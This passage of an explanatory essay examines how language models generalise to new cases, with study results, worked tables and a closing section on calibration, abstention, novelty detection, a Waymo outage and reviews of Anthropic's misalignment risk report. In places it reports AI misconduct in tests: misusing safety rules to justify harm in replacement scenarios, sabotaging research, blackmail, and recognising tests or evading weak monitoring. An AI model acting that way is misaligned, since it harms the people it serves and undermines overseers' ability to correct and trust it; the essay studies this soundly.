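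Li and colleagues compared the approaches by writing three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added many detailed subrules, at about the same length as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct in the replacement tests and made models less likely to misuse their safety rules to justify harm.

| Spec | Misused rules: Qwen2.5-32B | Misused rules: Qwen3-32B |
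|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules and many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules and their reasons | 2% | 0% |

Explaining the reasons for rules worked better than adding subrules against this kind of misuse, which makes sense because a model that has learned a rule's purpose can't easily turn the rule against it. But all three specs contained rules, so the experiment supports explaining rules more than it supports replacing them with judgement, and it doesn't show how a model would behave with values alone.

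The instructions that produced Anthropic's best refusals also combined the two. They told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, follow established rules, argue openly against any it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. An agent that followed them would object to an unfair shutdown and then accept it, much as Judge Norton said she would apply a law she disliked and add a footnote saying so.

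## What decides which mechanism a model uses

In most of the eight cases, the evidence points to a mixture of mechanisms.

| Case | What was new | Account best supported | Strength of the evidence | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal disputes | Combination of familiar facts | Rule use, or imitation of written opinions | Weak, since the verdicts fit both | 2024–2025 |
| Invented words | Word built from familiar parts | Retrieval for -ity and -ness, something rule-like for "a" and "an" | Moderate | Mainly 2021 |
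| Arithmetic | Gap in a known range | Procedures and shortcuts built from remembered pieces | Strong, from retraining and internal tests | 2019–2024 |
| Letter strings and grids | Rule made up for the puzzle | Written rules that the model tests and revises | Strong for the newest models only | 2020–2026 |
| Orbits and chess | New question, or strange positions | Learned look-ahead plus habits in chess, undecided for orbits | Strong for selected chess puzzles | 2024–2026, specialised networks |
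| Open mathematical problems | No known answer | Deliberation with checking | Moderate, with the source of ideas unknown | 2026 |
| Moral verdicts | Familiar rule, unusual circumstances | Rule-like defaults that context can shift | Weak | 2022–2026 |
| Dilemmas for AI agents | Familiar principle, new setting and stakes | A general principle or a character | Strong against copying, weak between the other two | Mainly 2024–2025 |

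The table can't show what causes these differences, because the cases differ in several ways at once. Retrieval does best with invented words, but most of that evidence comes from a 2021 model that answered immediately. The best results on grids come from 2026 models that could write down rules and test them. Researchers have to change one condition at a time to separate the causes.

### One test item, worked through

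The exemplar formula from the first section shows why the purple circle matters in the naming test by Dasgupta and colleagues. The learner must name a green circle, and has seen the purple one only in the second condition. In the formula, distance is the number of features on which an example differs from the green circle, and c is 1.

| Stored object | Name | Distance from green circle | Similarity |
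|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | 1 | 0.368 |
| Purple diamond | fep | 2 | 0.135 |
| Purple circle (second condition only) | fep | 1 | 0.368 |

Adding the purple circle lowers the probability of "dax" from 73% (0.368 ÷ 0.503) to 42% (0.368 ÷ 0.871). A learner with the rule "green things are daxes" answers "dax" in both cases.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same kind of drop on real data. They trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using only reviews without the word "film". It then correctly classified 84% of the test reviews, which all contained the word and had the same verdict (for example, positive). When the training data also included negative reviews with "film", accuracy fell to 30%, because the network treated the word as a sign of a bad review. In a test with photographs, a network recognised blond men as men 75% of the time when its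 training data contained no blond women, and 60% of the time when it did. The extra examples were all consistent with the correct rule, so they would not have made a model that used the rule less accurate.

### Examples in the weights and in the prompt

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave a version of this test to small transformers. The transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, the transformers chose the two names about equally often, as an exemplar user would. The first result is the opposite of what Dasgupta and colleagues had found in other types of network, so the type of network or the form of the data must matter too.

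Large language models were more rule-like when given examples in the prompt. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved as if it judged new cases by their similarity to the examples. Chan and colleagues suspected that training on language makes models favor rules, because language combines a limited set of parts in regular ways. They then trained a small transformer on prompts that only a rule could solve, and it applied rules to new prompts too. This shows that training can make a model use rules, but not that ordinary text has this effect in large models.

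Chan and colleagues could not run the test on information in a large model's weights because that would have meant retraining the model. Later work on fine-tuning suggests that the pattern from small transformers does not carry over. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and Chaudhry gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt. But in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages, fine-tuning beat learning from the prompt in most models when the test strings came from the same range as the examples.

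### Switching strategy during training

A network can also change its strategy as it trains. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict the next ball drawn from an urn (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*). Suppose the training urns contained 20%, 50% and 80% red balls, and a new urn produces 60 red balls in 100 draws. A memorising strategy picks the 50% urn as the closest match and gives the next ball a 50% chance of being red. A generalising strategy uses the share of red balls drawn so far and puts the chance at about 60%.

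Transformers trained on few urns memorised, and those trained on many generalised. In between, they generalised at first and switched to memorising with more training. Memorising predicts the training urns better, so it is surprising that they generalised at all. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a rational trade-off between fit and complexity:

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

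N is the number of training steps, and the constants γ and α determine how quickly evidence from the data builds up. The advantage in fit is the difference between the two strategies' average errors on the training data. The extra complexity grows with the number of urns to store. To estimate it, the researchers compressed the code and data that each strategy needs and compared the sizes. A third constant sets how heavily complexity counts. Log-odds of 0 give the two strategies equal weight, and log-odds of 5 give memorising 99% of the weight.

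The numbers below are invented, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N^(1−α) is the square root of N.

| Training steps | Few urns: advantage 0.1, complexity 10 | Many urns: advantage 0.05, complexity 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 (1% memorising) | −37.5 (almost 0%) |
| 10,000 | 0 (50%) | −35 (almost 0%) |
| 22,500 | 5 (99%) | −32.5 (almost 0%) |
| 640,000 | 70 (almost 100%) | 0 (50%) |

The percentages are weights in an average of the two strategies' predictions. At 50%, the transformer's probability of red for the new urn would be about 55%, halfway between those predictions.

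The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely with only three adjustable constants. But these tasks allowed only two plausible strategies, both of which the researchers could write out in advance, and a language model has many more strategies available. The trade-off is also rational only for a learner that prefers simple solutions, a preference Wurgaft and colleagues assume based on earlier work.

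A preference for simple solutions helps with new cases because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard argument that at most 2^k predictors can be described in k bits or fewer. For 10 bits, that is at most 1,024 predictors. If a wrong predictor has an even chance of fitting each example, the chance that any of the 1,024 fits 20 examples by luck is about one in a thousand.

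The network that learned modular addition by rotation switched in the other direction, from memorising to a general procedure. The formula partly accounts for this. Once both solutions fit the training pairs perfectly, the network should end up using the general procedure because it is simpler. The formula doesn't explain why the network memorised first.

### Regularity and variety of the data

More varied training also favoured generalising in other experiments. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified model trained on 10 tasks got worse at new tasks as training continued, while one trained on 100 tasks steadily improved.

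More data of the same kind can help or hurt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of N examples:

total cost = cost of describing the model + N × extra cost per example

Suppose a network must tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Judging by the background takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per photograph. Judging by the bird's body takes 400 bits, plus 0.1 per photograph. Using both the body and the peculiarities of each location takes 2,000 bits and nothing per photograph. With these invented numbers, the background gives the shortest total description for up to 750 photographs, the body for up to 16,000, and the body with location details beyond that. Only the body is a safe guide at a new location. In experiments with coloured digits, networks changed features in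 the order this account predicts. Photographs from more varied places would make the background a poorer guide, so the network would switch to the body sooner.

The way a text states a fact also matters. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a small language model on stories about invented things such as "pezzdens", which are fast. When the stories only repeated this fact, the model kept the association in 90% of tests that added an irrelevant detail. But when the added detail should have made "fast" more likely, such as a strong engine on an aeroplane, it did so in only 3% of tests. A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explanations gave the best overall score, but the gain over repetition was small (51% against 47%). Every version nearly always failed to tell a weakened association from a contradicted one.

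Variety is the best supported of the four factors because researchers have deliberately changed it in several unrelated tasks and mostly got the same result. In one exception, the photographs of blond women made the training data more varied but left one combination missing, and the network did worse.

### Model size

Chan and colleagues found that larger language models were more rule-like, but other results suggest the opposite. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers memorised more, and in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger models needed more data before they switched from memorising to generalising. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that larger networks relied more on exemplars in toy problems.

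These results are compatible if increasing a model's size mainly gives it more capacity. On a small, fixed set of tasks, a larger network can store every case. Ordinary text contains far too many cases to store, but it also has many regularities, and a larger model can represent more of these regularities. Chan and colleagues saw no effect of size in transformers trained on artificial data, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

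Larger models are not reliably better at recognising when a generalisation stops applying. Mun and colleagues tested open models with 14 million to 32 billion weights. The larger ones were better at ignoring irrelevant details, but worse at responding to details that should have strengthened an association. The smallest model responded to such details in 82% of tests, while the largest were close to chance.

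### Stating the rule in the prompt

In 2024, telling a model a rule often helped little. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. The models learned to translate mainly from the book's example sentences, and the study found no evidence that they could use its explanations effectively.

Newer evidence is more favourable to stated rules. Zimmerman and colleagues put the same list of rare letter pairs in two prompts. One asked for an ordinary English story, and the other described the pairs as parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In four of five models, the description had a clear effect beyond that of seeing the list. But the list also affected the English stories in all five models. A stated rule can therefore guide a model, though the examples around it still have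 an influence.

Ordinary tests may not show how well a model has learned a rule trained into its weights. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) compared training data produced with and without a worked solution next to the rules. The resulting models were about equally accurate in ordinary use, but they differed by 24 to 35 percentage points when they had to apply the same new rule several times in a row.

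### Room for written steps

Writing out its reasoning helps a model most on problems that take many successive steps, such as weighing legal distinctions. Doing so barely changed Claude Opus 5's ratings of well-known moral dilemmas. A model still has to use retrieval to produce each step.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed components of a language model's weights that matter for only a few inputs. Before the edit, the model worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and correctly gave the total as 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220. It could still follow the procedure but had lost something it needed to add the numbers.

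### One scale or two mechanisms

So far, "rule" and "retrieval" have stood for different mechanisms, but they could also be two ends of one scale, as Pothos proposed.

Some evidence from inside language models suggests that the difference between recall and reasoning is a matter of degree. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activity by subtracting its average on recall questions from its average on reasoning questions. Questions that need more reasoning lie further along this direction (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in two models), and programming tasks, which need both, lie near the middle. Shifting the activity towards the end suited to the task improved the models' answers, so the direction affects the answers as well as tracking the type of question.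 *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question but examines whether it stays the same after further training. The contrast between recall and reasoning also differs from the one between analogy and rules, because recalling a capital city involves no comparison with similar cases.

Merullo and colleagues also found a gradual change. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept after the edit that spoiled the sheep problem.

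| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Both sides can cite this result. The edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logic intact, so the two must depend on partly different weights. But it reduced performance on facts and arithmetic more than on logic and less than on recitation.

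Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) doubt that the distinction between analogy and rules makes sense for networks like GPT-2. Jian and Manning (2026) had argued in *Humans and transformer LMs* that GPT-2 learns abstract classes of verbs before it learns the individual verbs, because it separated verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" before it picked up the differences within each group. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski responded by simulating learners that stored each verb separately and had no classes. These learners still separated the classes first in 70% of runs when each observation had a small enough effect on them, though they never did when the effect was large. The order of learning therefore can't show that GPT-2 has abstract classes. They add that learning which words follow "give" already includes learning what it has in common with "sell",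 so there may be no separate abstraction to find.

The best evidence for distinct mechanisms comes from small networks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) showed a transformer two labelled handwritten characters and asked it to label a third. They then swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the transformer followed the swapped labels, but later it gave the label it had learned in training. These strategies give opposite answers to the same prompt, so they are distinct and not just different degrees of one tendency. They still share parts, since the second of the network's two layers hardly changed during the switch. The earlier strategy could also emerge quickly only because the later one was developing at the same time.

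A model may also rely more on one mechanism without relying less on the other, which a single scale cannot show. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately, using an artificial grammar. Perfect knowledge of the grammar shortens the description of a sequence by 14.51 bits. If a network compresses its training sequences by more than that, the excess must come from remembering those sequences. A network could reach the full 14.51 bits on new sequences and still remember many from training.

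Graded behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. The 55% forecast for the new urn is the average of two strategies' definite but different answers, even though it looks like a compromise. In small networks, researchers can identify such strategies and watch one replace the other. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model's everyday judgements, where many strategies may contribute to the same answer.

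## When to trust a model's judgement in a new case

Someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer can consider how analogy, rules and deliberation would each go wrong, even without knowing which one produced the answer. The three fail in different kinds of cases, with different signs of failure.

### How each mechanism fails

Retrieval fails when the nearest stored cases are missing or misleading. The cook from the first section remembers that miso kept for months, so she might keep a low-salt paste that looks just like miso, and it would spoil. She would have no warning, because the comparison would seem as easy as usual. Such errors are also local. When researchers removed neighbouring sums from GPT-2's training data, the model failed only in the middle of the gap, so a test that missed the middle would have shown no errors.

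Rules fail when something they assume is no longer true. A jar opened three days ago passes the 14-day rule, but if the fridge has broken down, it may still make the cook ill. A bad rule gives the wrong answer in every case of the same kind, and every copy of a model that uses it makes the mistake at the same time. This increases the damage, but it also makes the fault easier to find, because a single altered-rule test can expose it.

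Deliberation fails when a premise or forecast is wrong, even if the rest of the argument is sound. The fire officer at the overpass correctly predicted what two devices would do to the woman's back, but did not foresee that the belt would be too big for her. A long argument has more places for such a mistake. A reader can check the written steps for it, but this only helps if the model used those steps to reach its answer.

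A model that relies on a persona can misjudge a case when the prompt suggests the wrong character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name, although the facts and options were the same. Users therefore can't predict this kind of error from the facts of a case alone. The best check is to present the same case under different names and in different settings and see whether the decision changes. Training on reasons made such misconduct rarer in Anthropic's tests, but users can't tell from that result which character a new prompt will bring out.

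### Two conditions for trusting intuition

People who rely on human experts have a similar problem, because experts often can't explain their intuitions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, was impressed by how well intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

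Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't meet the first, however long they practise. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

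Kahneman and Klein consider an expert's own confidence an unreliable guide to whether their judgement can be trusted, because people without skill in a task usually can't tell that they lack it. Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession. An auditor may be very good with hard figures, such as unpaid bills, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

By these standards, arithmetic, chess and formal proofs are good places to trust a model, because their rules don't change and a program can check every answer during training. Law is less regular, and a model that learns from judicial opinions gets feedback about what judges write, which may leave out their actual reasons. On moral questions, developers can reward answers that people approve of, but people can approve of wrong answers, so a model trained this way could become very good at sounding wise without being right.

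Both conditions concern the environment in which the expert practised, so meeting them isn't enough to justify trust in a new case. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues met both, yet its moves on boards crowded with knights and rooks were about as good as random guesses. Kahneman and Klein saw the ability to recognise an unusual situation as part of genuine expertise. A model needs the same ability, or a separate system that detects unusual situations for it.

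### What an average hides

Suppose an insurer's model decides 10,000 claims. It has learned from many cases like 9,800 of them, and gets 99% of these right. The other 200 are new, such as damage caused by a device that went on sale after the insurer trained the model. It gets 60% of these right.

The model's overall accuracy of 98.2% doesn't show that a customer with a new kind of claim has a 40% chance of getting the wrong decision. The model makes 98 errors on the familiar claims and 80 on the new ones, so the new claims account for 45% of the errors even though they are only 2% of all claims.

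The insurer then adds a novelty detector, which sends unfamiliar claims to a member of staff. It catches 80% of the new claims and raises false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Familiar claims | New claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Model's errors without the detector | 98 | 80 | 178 |
| Claims the detector refers to staff | 490 | 160 | 650 |
| Model's errors on the remaining claims | 93 | 16 | 109 |

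The model now makes 109 errors instead of 178, but staff have to review 650 claims. Three quarters of those are familiar claims that the model would nearly always have decided correctly. If a more sensitive setting caught 95% of the new claims but raised false alarms on 20% of the familiar ones, the model would make 82 errors, 27 fewer, but staff would have to review 2,150 claims, 1,500 more.

The staff will make mistakes too. If they get 99% of the familiar claims and 80% of the new ones right, they add about 37 errors to the model's 109. The total could be higher, because the 40 new claims that the detector misses are likely to be those that look most familiar, and the model may do worse on these than on new claims in general. If it got only 30% of them right, it would make 28 errors on them instead of 16.

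### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Many detectors measure how far an input is from the training data and flag it if that distance exceeds a threshold. For example, a detector could use the total similarity from the exemplar formula, which is tiny for a jar unlike any the cook remembers.

It is hard to choose a measure of unfamiliarity that responds to the right differences. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that estimate how probable an image is, based on their training images. These networks should give unfamiliar images low probabilities. But those trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

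New situations are harder to detect in text because people describe them in ordinary words. The emails in the blackmail test look like any other office emails, and only their combination puts the model in an unusual position. A detector that compares wording would probably not flag them. One that compares situations would have to identify which features matter, which is much of the difficulty of judging a new case.

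It is also hard to measure how good a detector is. The insurer can establish that its detector catches 80% of new claims only by testing it on new claims that somebody has collected or invented. The figure may not hold for a kind of claim that nobody thought of.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, in different words, and treat disagreement as a warning. This should expose answers that depend on the wording or on the character the prompt suggests, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. For example, Llama 3.3 70B almost never changed its answer about who should get a kidney, apparently because it considered only one trait.

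### Confidence and abstention

A model can also report its confidence and leave uncertain cases to others. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other levels. Good calibration on average is not enough. If the insurer's model reported 98.2% confidence in every decision, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 claims, but its confidence would not help identify the 200 new ones.

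Calibration also tends to get worse on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating a model's confidence on increasingly distorted images. Every method became less well calibrated as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones.

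Common ways of scoring models discourage them from admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracts points for each wrong answer:

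penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. If a model's confidence is 95%, its expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

A model that abstains more often can make far fewer errors with little loss of accuracy. OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is about a third as many errors. But it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

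Models can get better at reasoning without getting better at recognising their limits. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, lacked essential information or rested on a false premise. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average. These models are now old and companies have had time to respond, but the mistakes that GPT-6 Astra overlooked in Epoch AI's 2026 research tasks suggest that the problem remains.

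Most of this evidence concerns questions where the model lacks a fact or the question has a flaw. A new case can be harder to recognise, because the model may have all the facts and a precedent that seems to fit. A high score for admitting ignorance of obscure facts is therefore only weak evidence that a model would notice when a familiar rule no longer applies.

### Too many cars asking for help

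Referring a case to a person works only if somebody is free to answer. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a power substation cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's hundreds of driverless taxis there stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

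The cars had a rule for this situation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request a confirmation check before going ahead. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

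The situation was therefore new only because so many of these cars met dark signals at once. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut raises requests to 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a car that asks for help waits an hour for a reply. The insurer would have the same problem if a storm raised the share of new claims from 2% to 40%, because its detector would then refer 3,500 of every 10,000 claims to staff instead of 650.

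Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Self-driving cars generally stop and request remote help when their software is uncertain. Stopping is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but a car stopped in an intersection can block an ambulance. Designers who let a system abstain therefore also have to decide what it should do while it waits. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park.

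Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the power cut, it began updating all its cars with information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders.

The update makes sense, because a dark signal is less ambiguous when the car has information about a power cut. But it deals with an event that Waymo has now seen. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which might damage roads as well as knock out signals. If the cars requested fewer checks then, they would depend more on their own judgement in a situation they had never met.

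Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the cars' waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether more staff would have prevented the jams. In a commentary on these jams and other recent incidents, Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, argued that the company should be much more forthcoming.

### How much present evidence can assure

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It could stay hidden for much longer than the stalled cars in San Francisco, which drivers noticed immediately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A model with the second kind could behave well in every situation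 its developers tried and still behave badly in a new one.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong in several ways. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as they get larger. This would weaken more than one part of the argument, because Anthropic relies on both experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones.

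A good record in use provides some reassurance. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Statisticians have a simple formula for what such a record can show. If n independent tasks pass without an incident, then with 95% confidence:

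true rate of incidents < about 3 ÷ n

If a model completes a million tasks without a failure, its failure rate is unlikely to be above three in a million, as long as future tasks resemble past ones. But if only 100 of those tasks gave the model a chance to gain by deceiving someone, the record shows only that a failure rate above about 3% is unlikely in that situation. If the situation never came up, the record puts no limit on the failure rate there.

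In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

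Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for this purpose, so they were judging the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low for the models the report covered. Because that judgement depends mainly on what those models could not do, it offers much less assurance about more capable ones.
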